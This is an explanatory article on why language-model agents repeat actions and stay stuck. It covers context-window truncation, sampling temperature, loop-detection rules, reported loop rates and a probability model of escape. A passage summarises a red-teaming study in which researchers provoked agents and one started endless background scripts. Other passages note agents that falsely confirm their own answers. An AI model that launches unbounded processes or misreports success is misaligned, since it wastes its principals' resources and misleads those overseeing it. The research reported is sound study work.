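# Short memory and repeated loops in language-model agents: why a stuck agent tends to stay stuck

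## What does an agent remember between steps, and when is it stuck?

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model receives a description of the situation, produces an action, and receives the result before it produces the next action. People use these agents to write software, search the web, fill in forms and play video games.

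An agent sometimes gets stuck, pressing the same button fifty times or opening the same few web pages in rotation until somebody stops it or its budget runs out. A common explanation is that the model's memory is limited to a short stretch of text, and once that text records only failed attempts, the model chooses each further action from almost the same input. To judge that explanation, we need to know fairly exactly what the model reads at each step and what counts as being stuck.

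### One step

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The program around it that lets it act is called the harness. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the harness processes inputs, orchestrates the model's tool calls, and returns results.

Take an invented case. An agent has the task of renewing a library card on the library's website. It has filled in a form, and a Continue button sits in the middle of the screen. One step then goes like this:

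1. The harness assembles the input: standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, a list of available tools (click, type, scroll, wait), its record of earlier steps and the latest screenshot.
2. The model reads all of this and produces some reasoning and a tool call, say a click on Continue.
3. The harness carries out the click, and the browser returns a new screenshot.
4. The harness appends the call and the screenshot to the history, and the next step begins with a slightly longer input.

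*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the same cycle through the source code of a real project. The program calls the model, finds a request for a web search in the reply, appends the model's message and a tool message to a list, and sends the longer list back to the model. It leaves this cycle only when a reply contains no tool request. Most harnesses also set a hard limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

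Nothing in this cycle changes the model. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and in ordinary use these stay fixed for the whole run. During training, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains, the harness runs many such loops in parallel and feeds the results back to update the model. But an agent in deployment that has pressed a dead button forty times has the same weights it had at the first press. If it behaves differently at the forty-first, either its input text has changed or chance has played a part.

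That text is the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to working memory and counts everything towards it: instructions, tool definitions, past messages, tool results, images, and the reply the model is writing. On some older Claude models, the interface removes earlier reasoning once a new user message arrives, so the model can read its past actions but not the reasons for them.

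A harness can also let the agent keep notes. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) describes a tool that lets the model write to files outside the window and read them back later, even in a new session. A note affects the next action only after the harness or the model has brought it back into the window. An agent's memory of a run therefore consists of the text in its window and any notes it can reread.

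### Keeping the history short

Long runs still outgrow context windows, even though the windows have become very large. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for every model in the company's line-up in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000. The example agent in Isabella He's guide reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or nearly 330,000 tokens before it writes anything. Screenshots are limited too. Anthropic accepts at most 600 images in a single request, so an agent that receives one per step could keep a complete visual record for at most 600 steps.

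Harnesses often cut old content long before the context window is full. Every token kept must be paid for again at the next step, and models recall details less accurately as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. By default, the tools that Isabella He describes clear old tool results at 100,000 tokens and summarise the conversation at 150,000. Whoever builds the harness therefore largely decides how far back an agent can see.

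*Context as an Environment* (2026) formalizes the problem using $S_t$ for the complete record of the session at step $t$ and $C$ for the capacity of the context window in tokens. The harness must build the next view, $c_{t+1}$, from $S_t$, with $|c_{t+1}| \leq C$. There are four usual ways to do this.

The first approach is to keep everything until it no longer fits. The model loses nothing, but the run can't continue once the context window is full. Anthropic's interface rejects an input larger than the window, and the example program in Isabella He's guide stops at that point.

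A sliding window keeps only the last $W$ steps. With $W = 5$, a model choosing step 20 reads only steps 15 to 19. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) compares a policy of this kind with keeping the full history and with keeping recent steps plus a summary, using an agent that enters expense claims in business software.

An agent's history can be cut by size or by type of content. *BudgetBench* (2026) cuts by size, keeping the system prompt and as many of the newest messages as fit. This needs no extra call to the model, but it discards older evidence, some of which may turn out to be decisive. A gentler method, which Isabella He calls tool-result clearing, cuts by type. It replaces each old tool result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call. By default, it keeps the three most recent tool uses in full. For the library agent, this would leave a list of clicks on Continue,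 most with no record of what happened next.

Summarising replaces older history with a shorter account, usually written by the same model. Agents typically keep their recent turns word for word and summarise only what came before, as *SmoothAgent* (2026) notes. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of looping agents, uses a typical setup. Once the history passes 4,096 tokens (a deliberately tight limit), its harness keeps the system prompt, the task and the six latest messages, and replaces everything in between with a summary. The harness instructs the summarising model to include exact values, results and executed actions, but the model can still leave something out, and the omission is permanent if nothing else stores the original.

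Cutting and summarising are both called compression. Notes stored outside the context avoid the permanent loss of information that compression causes, but *MarkovSim* (2026) points out that they help only if the agent retrieves the right one at the right time.

Suppose the library agent read at step 8 that applicants must tick a declaration at the foot of the form. At step 12 it presses Continue, and nothing happens because the box is still empty, below the visible part of the page. With $W = 5$, the instruction has left the window by the time the model chooses step 14. If the agent keeps pressing, then by step 17 the window holds five clicks on Continue and five copies of one screenshot, and a sixth click would not change it. (The probability argument about escape starts from this situation.) With the full history, the instruction would still be there at step 17. With a summary, it would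 be there only if a model had judged it worth including several steps earlier, before anything had gone wrong.

### Temperature

The same window need not produce the same action every time. A model writes its output one token at a time. At each position it gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to these. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is:

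$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the library agent's choice depends on a single token, and at $T = 1$ the model gives 90% to clicking again and 10% to scrolling down, or odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, which reduces the chance of scrolling to about 1.2%. As $T$ approaches zero, that chance also approaches zero. In the limit, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so the agent clicks again and never scrolls.

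Under greedy decoding, an identical input should produce an identical output. Real systems come close to this, but Anthropic warns in its interface documentation that results vary a little even at a temperature of 0.0. Chen and colleagues use greedy decoding for their main agent, so their results mostly describe an agent with almost no randomness to help it get unstuck.

On many recent models, developers can't raise the temperature to try to free a stuck agent. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the setting has no effect on that model. Kimi, the developer platform of the Chinese company Moonshot, lists it as unmodifiable for its K2.6 model. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer's error message shows that OpenAI's interface accepts only a value of 1.

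### The state and the screen

The library agent's trouble comes partly from forgetting and partly from not seeing everything that matters. A screenshot shows what the browser displays, but the true state of the environment also includes the empty box further down, the scripts running in the page, and the records on the library's server. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it grades agents. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. WebArena, a set of test tasks for web agents, likewise checks whether an order went through rather than relying on a confirmation page alone.

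Two different states can look identical to an agent. Suppose the screenshot after a click is the same whether the library's server is slow and the next page will arrive in ten seconds, or the declaration is unticked and the page will never arrive. The agent should wait in the first case and scroll down in the second. It can't tell which case it is in from the current screenshot alone. It needs the history, such as how often it has already clicked, how long it has waited, and what an earlier page required. A harness that discards this history can leave the agent unable to distinguish situations it could otherwise have told apart.

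### A rule for loops

It helps to have a definition of looping that a program can apply. Chen and colleagues offer a simple one. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. A function $\kappa$ tidies the call, so that spacing and the order of arguments make no difference. The signature of a step is then $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, and

$$s_t = 1 \text{ if } x_t = x_i \text{ for some } i < t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

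A step is a looping action if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same observation, byte for byte. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. For example, an agent isn't looping if it checks a download twice and finds it at 40%, then 60%.

Their worked example comes from an agent that counts clusters of online servers on a grid. One of its tools finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches from row 3, column 0, and gets back the position 3,0. After some useful work elsewhere, it runs the same search twice more and gets 3,0 both times, because nothing has marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are looping actions. Later in the run, the agent does mark the server, which it had to do before the same search could return a different position.

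So the match can be any distance back, and Chen and colleagues label the whole run as looping if it contains a single repeat. That threshold is low, and this agent got past the obstacle by itself. The detector in OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, has a higher threshold. It reports an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row.

The exact rule can flag an agent that isn't stuck and miss one that is. If the library's server is slow, an agent that sensibly waits, looks, and waits again will trigger the rule. If the page has a clock, every screenshot differs from the last by a few pixels, so fifty presses of a dead button produce fifty different observations and the rule misses the loop. A detector that works from screenshots has to ignore details like the clock.

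Hou and colleagues use the word "loop" differently, for a flaw in the program that lets a feedback path keep calling models and tools with no effective limit. They exclude cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the source code. The two problems are easy to confuse because both cost money. A cap of 100 turns fixes the flaw in the program, but the library agent can still use all 100 turns on Continue.

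### Three ways to be stuck

In the simplest case, the dead button, the agent repeats one action. Each press after the first has the same signature, and both the exact rule and the OpenHands detector will detect the repetition.

An agent can also loop through several screens. The library agent presses Continue, gets nowhere, opens the help page, follows a link to the home page, returns to the form, and presses Continue again. Each move looks reasonable on its own. The exact rule searches the whole run, so it flags every step from the second lap onward. A detector that waits for four identical steps in a row never fires, and the agent may miss the cycle too. The cycle is four steps long, so with $W = 4$, when the model is back at the form on the hundredth lap, its window contains one failed press of Continue but no record of the ninety-eight before it. With $W = 3$, the window doesn't contain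 even that press, and the model chooses the button with no record of having tried it.

Varied wandering is the hardest case to identify. An agent in a large cave in a video game may spend days trying different passages, fighting different opponents and drawing up new plans without ever finding the exit. This isn't strictly a loop. Almost every step can bring an observation that is new in some detail, so the exact rule may never detect it. Detecting it takes an outside measure of progress, such as the areas reached in a game or the tests passed in a programming task. It also takes a judgement about how long to wait, because a slow but thorough search looks much the same until it succeeds.

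## How often do agents loop, and does looping cost them the task?

Researchers report that agents loop at rates from under 4% to over 70%, but they used different models and tasks and counted different things.

### Running out of turns

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early large comparison, tested 27 language models on eight kinds of task, including querying databases, shopping on a simulated website and doing chores in a text-based house. The temperature was zero, and the harness cut the history to about 3,500 tokens. Tasks most often went unfinished because of an outcome the paper calls "Task Limit Exceeded". It accounted for 82.5% of runs on lateral thinking puzzles and 67.9% on questions about a knowledge graph (a large network of linked facts), but only 8.0% on databases. Commercial models ended this way in 24.9% of cases and open models in 36.9%.

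The published shares count both agents that used up their turns and agents that repeated themselves for many turns, so they can't be read as loop rates. An agent can run out of turns without looping. In the lateral thinking puzzles, for example, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to reconstruct a strange story, and it can reach the limit while asking something new every time. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) describes another way to reach the limit, in which an agent carries out its operations but never submits an answer.

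Liu and colleagues print one unmistakable loop, from a task in which GPT-3.5-turbo has to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. The agent walks to cabinet 1, opens it, finds a cloth and closes it. Then it tries to examine cabinet 2 without walking there, and the game replies that cabinet 1 is closed. The agent apologises for the confusion, examines cabinet 1, opens it and finds the cloth again. It repeats this four-step cycle until it has opened cabinet 1 five times, then tries to examine cabinet 2 three times in a row before the transcript ends. GPT-4, in the same room, walks to each cabinet in turn and eventually finds the soap on the countertop.

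Different detection rules produce very different results on the GPT-3.5-turbo run:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Same call and same observation as at any earlier step (Chen and colleagues) | 14 of the 20 answered steps are looping actions |
| Same call three times in a row, whatever comes back | One repetition, at the very last step |
| Same call and same observation four times in a row (OpenHands) | No loop |

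The transcript is only about a thousand words long, so the agent's context probably included all its failed attempts, even with a limit of 3,500 tokens. A short memory is therefore unlikely to explain this loop.

### Repeated calls and repeated reasoning

Government AI safety institutes from several countries counted repetition more directly in the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two open models, identified only as Model E and Model F, attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, at a temperature of 0.7 and with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

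The testers called an attempt repetitive if the agent made the same tool call with exactly the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4% of Model F's attempts and 28.9% of Model E's. They also compared each piece of the agent's reasoning with the one before it, using Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are typically the sets of words in the two texts, so identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. The testers called the reasoning stagnant if the score passed 0.75. They found stagnant reasoning in 3.6% of Model F's attempts and 55.3% of Model E's. Model E therefore looped about fifteen times as often as Model F when judged by its reasoning, compared with a little over twice as often when judged by its calls.

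Neither measure accounts for what a call returned. One of the testers' examples is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times. If the session was a text adventure, the three moves may have led to three new places, and Chen and colleagues' rule wouldn't flag any of them. In another, the agent writes at turn 71 that it is giving up because the system doesn't respond to tool calls, then calls the tool for giving up. It does exactly the same at turn 72. Apparently that tool wasn't responding either, so the agent had no way to quit.

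Model F's lower looping rates are partly due to its often quitting early, which left it less time to loop. It abandoned around 40% of its failed runs, compared with under 10% for Model E, and the testers noticed that repetition often came just before it gave up.

### Shares of failures, runs and calls

Teams of agents also loop. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways such teams fail, based on more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The most common failure is step repetition, at 15.7%, as Meiklejohn (2026) notes in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. The 14 shares add up to 100%, so 15.7% is a share of all recorded failures, not of runs, and one run can contain several failures.

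The share of runs with repeated steps can be much higher. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. For Gemini-3-Flash, it reports step repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs, though the wording leaves some doubt about which figure belongs to which group. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, about 12% of tool calls duplicated an earlier call. Most of these were retries of a failed call with the mistake still in it.

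Labelling step repetition takes some judgement about whether the agent was making progress. Cemri and colleagues use a language model to label runs at scale, after checking that it agrees well with human annotators. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* counts equivalent actions as well as identical ones, which takes even more judgement. An agent that reads the same file with two different commands might count as looping under that definition, but not under any of the rules in the table.

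### Loops that people wrote

In all these cases, the model could have chosen a different action. Sometimes, though, the repetition comes from the instructions or from the program.

The best-known loop in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came from an instruction. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run programs. Early on, two of them seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner shut one down. This was a false alarm, because a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

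The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. One of them asked Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write a timestamp into a file and watch that same file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Finally, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to every message from the other with some thoughts and a follow-up question. The two agents kept replying for at least nine days.

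The exchange used about 60,000 tokens. The agents were following an instruction that had no end, so they weren't stuck in the way the library agent was. While following it, they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. A rule based on exact repeats would probably miss most of the conversation, because the messages kept changing.

Hou and colleagues scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops and confirmed 68 feedback paths with no effective limit, spread over 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the total. One of these projects, LiteRAG, prompts the model for a plan and retries without limit whenever it can't parse the reply. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again.

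Such a program keeps looping only as long as the model's replies trigger another round. A model that stops when it should might never expose the flaw, so we can't infer from the 0.7% how often agents loop in use.

### Have loops become rare?

Most of these counts are for models that have since been surpassed. The newest models tested are from the generation of Gemini-3-Flash. None of the studies reports a rate for the leading models of autumn 2026, so the counts can't show whether loops have become rare in those models.

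Models differ widely in how often they loop on the same work. On the IT tasks, Jha and colleagues counted 86 instances of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash. Shapira and colleagues write that many recent models no longer get stuck repeating their own text, which is a simpler kind of loop, but that reasoning models can still loop in new ways.

### Does looping cause the failure?

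In the joint testing exercise, attempts with many tool calls but few distinct ones usually scored at or near zero. This suggests that looping makes agents fail, although an agent may also loop because it doesn't know how to solve the task, in which case it would have failed anyway.

The testers had a language model scan attempts on InterCode, one of the two sets of challenges, for signs of trouble. It flagged repetitive actions much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. However, the testers defined a hard task as one with an average pass rate below half. The same pattern would therefore appear if difficulty causes loops or if loops cause failure, since failures lower a task's pass rate and can move it into the hard group.

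Something outside the agent may also have caused both the looping and the failures. The same scan found failed attempts to reach the internet on almost every one of about 40 hard tasks and on very few easy ones. An agent that needs a file it can't download may well repeat the download and then fail the task. The testers thought that tasks with faults of this kind could still be solved in other ways, so the agent would still be partly responsible.

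The length of a run matters too. Failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. Suppose that half the messages come from the agent, that each of its turns has a 1% chance of starting a loop, and that loops do no harm at all. The chance of at least one loop is then

$$1 - 0.99^{14} \approx 13\%$$

in a successful run of 14 turns, and

$$1 - 0.99^{66} \approx 48\%$$

in a failed run of 66. Failed runs would contain loops nearly four times as often, even though no loop had caused a failure.

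Other comparisons suggest that agents often complete tasks despite looping. Model E looped more than Model F on both measures, yet it solved more of the InterCode tasks, 67.5% against 56.5% in one set of runs. In the IT study, repetition was common in both successful and failed runs. An agent can repeat a bad call several times, correct it and still finish the task. Whether the agent had wrongly confirmed its own answer distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better than repetition did. With Gemini-3-Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

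Two parts of the joint exercise come closer to an experiment, because the testers changed one setting and kept the rest the same. In one, they doubled the token limit to 5 million. This produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, the harder set of challenges. If loops hurt performance only by wasting tokens, the larger budget should have rescued some of these attempts. The result is consistent with an agent whose chance of escaping a loop has stopped improving, but it is equally consistent with a model that couldn't have solved these challenges on any budget.

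When the testers also raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool messages from Model E on InterCode rose by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%. More variety didn't help by itself, but a higher temperature makes every choice more random, including the good ones, so this doesn't isolate the effect of looping either. To isolate it, researchers would have to break the loops in some runs, leave them alone in others on the same tasks, and compare the success rates.

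## Why does a short memory make escape unlikely?

A simple probability argument shows how a short memory can keep an agent's chance of escape from improving. This is one possible reason why doubling the token limit did so little for the agents in the joint exercise. The argument is theoretical, but several of its steps closely resemble ones in published work.

### From a full window to a constant chance

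The library agent is clicking Continue on a form whose declaration box is still unticked, and its harness keeps only the last $W$ steps. Let $x$ be one failed step, made up of the click and the unchanged screenshot that follows.

The model draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its input. That input consists of the instructions and the task, which never change, and the record of the last $W$ steps. After one failed click, the record holds one $x$ and $W-1$ older steps, and each further failed click replaces an older step with another $x$. While the record is filling with $x$s, the input changes at every step, so the chance of trying something else can rise or fall.

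After $W$ failed clicks, the record is $x, x, \ldots, x$. One more click pushes the oldest $x$ out and puts a new one in, and the model reads exactly what it read before. The window is now saturated. Let $q$ be the chance that the next step takes the agent out of the loop. From here on, $q$ has the same value at every step until the agent gets out. Nothing except the window carries over from one step to the next, so the draws are independent, and

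$$P(\text{still stuck after } n \text{ more steps}) = (1-q)^n.$$

The agent takes $1/q$ steps on average to escape. With $q = 0.01$, the average is 100 steps, and the chance of escaping within 100 steps is 63%. With $q = 0.001$, the average is 1,000 steps, and the chance of escaping within 100 steps is about 10%. Time already spent stuck doesn't change these figures, so an agent with $q = 0.01$ that has been stuck for 3,000 steps still needs another 100 on average.

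An agent that learns from its failures might have a 1% chance of escape at the first step, rising by one percentage point with each failure. After 20 steps, it would have a 10% chance of still being stuck, compared with 82% for an agent whose chance of escape stays at 1% at every step.

Many stuck agents alternate between several useless actions. If the library agent switches between clicking Continue and waiting, and both return the same screenshot, a window of five steps gives it only $2^5 = 32$ possible inputs. The chance of escape may differ between these inputs, but none of them shows how long the agent has been stuck.

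In statistics, the chance that something happens at a given step, if it hasn't happened yet, is called a hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates one for agents that could end their episode at any point within 20 steps, using

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \mathbf{X}_i^T\boldsymbol{\beta}.$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the hazard for agent $i$ at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for each step, and $\mathbf{X}_i$ describes the run's conditions. A researcher could fit the same model with escape from a loop as the event. If the argument holds, $\alpha_t$ should level off once the window is saturated, at least among runs stuck in the same trap.

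If the hazard is constant, what happens next does not depend on the past. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested this idea on failure rather than escape. A constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted several agents' results on software and research tasks roughly as well as a more complicated curve. Ord remarked that such memorylessness would be surprising in a reasoning agent. It is much less surprising in a saturated agent, because that agent has no record of its earlier failures.

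### The size of q

The argument so far shows that $q$ is constant, but not that it is small. An agent that reads five identical failures and reliably tries something else has a $q$ close to 1 and leaves at once, so its short memory does no harm in that trap. The value of $q$ depends on the model, the instructions, the temperature and the number of ways out.

Temperature alone can greatly change how long an agent stays stuck. At $T = 1$, the library agent had a 10% chance of scrolling down. If scrolling is enough to get it out of the loop, the mean wait is 10 steps. Halving the temperature raises the mean wait to 82 steps, and halving the temperature again raises the wait to 6,562.

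With greedy decoding and an unchanging environment, $q$ can only be 0 or 1, because the saturated window always leads to the same action, which either leaves the loop or doesn't. If the agent is still in the loop after that action and the window is unchanged, then $q = 0$ and the agent will never leave. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested language models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and deleted their failed tool calls from the history so that they could retry from a clean context. This multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6, because the deletion restored the input that had produced the mistake.

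One could measure $q$ by freezing a saturated window and sampling the next action many times. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) comes close. It takes runs in which an agent repeated an action, freezes the context after the repeats have accumulated, and tests whether the model repeats the action again. The contexts contain at most six repetitions. In one printed example, the model clicks the same element again, and its output gives no sign that it has done so before. In another, the model detects the repetition and clicks something else.

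The closest published version of this argument is in *Probing an Embodied LLM* by Zenkri and Brock (2026), who tested language models on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle of four interlocking parts. They suggest that when a part won't move, the model observes the same state again and gets "no novel contextual signal" to push it towards other actions. With a short window, the whole context stays the same, whereas a full history would at least show a growing number of failures. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the technical report on the joint testing exercise, instead attributes repeated actions to the agent's reasoning. On this account, the agent fails to process feedback, so it "thinks the same thought and therefore executes the same action."

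### An agent that never repeats what it remembers

An agent can use its memory sensibly and still never escape. For example, an agent might face a screen with ten possible actions, ranked from 1 (its favourite) to 10, and always try the highest-ranked action that is not in its window. Only the action ranked 8th works, and failed actions leave the screen unchanged.

With $W = 7$, the agent tries actions 1 to 7 in order. At step 8 all seven are in its window, so it picks action 8 and leaves.

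With $W = 6$, the agent also starts with actions 1 to 7. But by step 8 the record of action 1 has dropped out of the window, so action 1 is the agent's top choice again. The agent then repeats its top seven actions in the same order forever.

| Step | Window with $W = 7$ | Choice | Window with $W = 6$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8 (exit) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
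| 9 | – | – | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 1 | 2 |

In general, such an agent cycles through its top $W+1$ actions and finds an exit only if the exit ranks among them. One extra step of memory can therefore turn certain failure into certain escape, or make no difference. If the exit ranks 10th, for example, windows of six, seven and eight steps all fail, but a window of nine steps succeeds.

Language models behave a little like this. Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories of the small model Qwen3-8B and made two versions of each, one with the record of its latest completed tool call and one without. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. But having the record in context doesn't always prevent repetition. In about a quarter of runs with a compressed history, the model repeated a call that was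 still in its context word for word.

Physicists have studied a process similar to the ranking example, called the tourist walk. The walker moves among randomly placed points, always to the nearest one that it hasn't visited in the last $\mu$ steps. As *The influence of memory in deterministic walks in random media* (2008) explains, the walker wanders for a while, then falls into a cycle and never reaches a new point again. With $\mu = 1$, it soon goes back and forth between two points that are each other's nearest neighbours. *Deterministic walks in random media* notes that if the walker can't return to the point it has just left, any cycle must contain at least three points. A longer memory rules out short cycles but still allows longer ones.

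Computer scientists use the same idea deliberately in tabu search, a method that forbids recently made moves for a fixed number of steps, $T$ (no relation to temperature). Battiti, Brunato and Mascia (2007) give an example that amounts to three switches, with the cost

$$f = b_1 + 2b_2 + 3b_3 - 7b_1b_2b_3,$$

where each $b$ is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. Everything starts off, at a cost of 0. The best arrangement has all three switches on, at a cost of $-1$, but turning on any single switch first makes things worse. The search always makes the cheapest permitted move, even if the cost rises. With $T = 0$, it turns switch 1 on, turns it off again, and repeats this forever. With $T = 1$, it can't undo its last move, so it turns on switch 2, then switch 3, and arrives at the best arrangement.

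Battiti and colleagues show that, in larger problems of this kind, the search can't return to an earlier arrangement in fewer than $2(T+1)$ steps. If the nearest way out is too far away for the chosen $T$, the search never escapes.

Prohibiting too much can also hurt a search. *Linking Search Space Structure, Run-Time Dynamics, and Problem Difficulty* (2011) recommends the shortest prohibition period that avoids stagnation. Battiti and colleagues describe a stricter search that is never allowed to revisit an arrangement. With 20 switches, it has no allowed moves left after seeing only 11% of the arrangements.

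The library agent would run into a similar problem. Pressing Continue fails until the agent ticks the declaration, and then it is the right move. If the harness forbade any action that had failed in the last 50 steps, the agent could tick the declaration and then have to wait before it could press Continue. In the ranking example, a longer memory never hurts, but only because an action that has failed once will always fail.

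### Loops longer than the window

An agent can notice a loop by seeing a step recur only if its window is longer than the loop. In a cycle of $p$ different steps, each step recurs every $p$ steps, so a window of $p$ steps contains each step just once. The window length $W$ must be at least $p+1$ for the window to contain the same step twice.

More convincing evidence takes more room. For $r$ copies of one step, the window must satisfy

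$$W \geq (r-1)p + 1.$$

The library agent repeats a four-step cycle from form to help page to home page and back, so it needs to see five steps to find two copies of the same step and 13 to find four. An agent that goes through 30 screens before returning to the first needs 31 steps to see one repeat and 91 to see four copies. Anthropic's limit of 600 images in a request would fit four copies of a step only if the cycle had at most 199 steps.

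A single record of pressing Continue without effect might be enough to stop a model from trying again, and a window of $p$ steps is long enough to hold that record. But one failure is weak evidence that a second attempt would fail, because the server may have been slow or the click may have missed the button.

The constant-chance argument carries over to longer loops if we count laps instead of steps. Once every step in the window comes from the cycle, the agent reads the same input each time it reaches a given screen. Let $q_1, \ldots, q_p$ be its chances of leaving from each position. Its chance of leaving during one lap is

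$$Q = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{p}(1-q_j),$$

and the chance of still being stuck after $m$ laps is $(1-Q)^m$. If the library agent has a 1% chance of leaving at each of its four screens, then $Q$ is about 3.9%, and the agent needs 25 laps on average. On the hundredth lap it is no more likely to leave than on the third.

### Loops that last are mostly hard ones

The constant-chance argument does not determine the size of $q$, but agents soon leave traps that are easy to escape, so those still stuck after a long time are mostly in hard ones.

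Suppose that half of all traps have $q = 0.2$ and half have $q = 0.01$. At the start, the average chance of escape at the next step is 10.5%. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ failures the probability that a trap is hard is

$$P(\text{hard} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.99^n}{0.99^n + 0.8^n}.$$

| Failures so far | Probability that the trap is hard | Chance of escape at the next step |
|---|---|---|
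| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 99.98% | 1.0% |

Across all runs, the chance of escape falls to about an eighth of its starting value in 20 steps. This happens because agents in easy traps escape early, leaving mostly those in hard traps. The chance of escape doesn't fall within any single trap.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models that tried each of 128 mathematics problems many times from scratch. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The results for individual problems followed this formula, but the average over all problems improved much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny values of $p$ made up most of those still unsolved. A saturated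 agent is in a similar position, since each of its steps is in effect a fresh attempt from the same input.

This makes pooled data hard to interpret. If the escape rate across hundreds of stuck agents declines over time, the cause could be a mixture of easy and hard traps, or individual agents could be getting more stuck.

The same problem has already come up in research on long tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord no longer thinks failure rates are constant and now thinks they "systematically decline as the task goes on." But Zhao proves that many of the declining curves could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if some tasks are harder than others. Ord had raised that possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

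Zhao also shows how repeated runs can help, and the method works for traps too. Pairs of runs can distinguish a mixture of easy and hard traps from identical traps that become harder to escape over time, which single runs can't do. Suppose two copies of an agent start in the same trap, with the same saturated window, and run independently. In the mixture above, each copy has a 41% chance of still being stuck after 20 steps. The chance that both are still stuck is 33%, because a stuck copy is probably in a hard trap, and the other copy is in the same trap. If instead all traps were alike and the chance of escape fell with time, the two outcomes would be independent, and both copies would still be stuck only $0.41^2$, or about 17%, of the time.

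### What a longer memory could tell the agent

An agent with a full record could draw the same inference itself. Trying again might still be reasonable after five failures, but after 20 the agent could conclude that its current approach has little chance of working, and go back to the instructions, restart the task or ask a person for help.

A short window removes this information. With $W = 5$, the library agent sees the same five failed clicks whether it has been stuck for 30 steps or 3,000. If it treats those clicks as its whole history, its estimate of the chance of a hard trap will stay at about 74%. It may decide each time that one more click is worth trying, and each decision can seem sensible given the evidence it has.

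In principle, an agent that knew its memory held only five steps could still infer that it was probably in a hard trap, even though it couldn't count the steps it had spent there. Before escaping, it would see a window full of failures 1.6 times on average in an easy trap and 95 times in a hard one. About 98% of such moments therefore occur in hard traps, so the agent should treat a window full of failures as a sign of serious trouble. This means that an agent with a short memory need not have a small $q$. A model could learn, or be instructed, to change course whenever everything it can see is the same failure.

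A longer record also helps only if the model responds to recorded failures by trying something else. In Gumaan's experiments, recording a failed call made small models more likely to write the same call again.

### What breaks the argument

The result depends on several assumptions, and ordinary agents break most of them to some degree.

| Assumption | What breaks it | What happens to $q$ |
|---|---|---|
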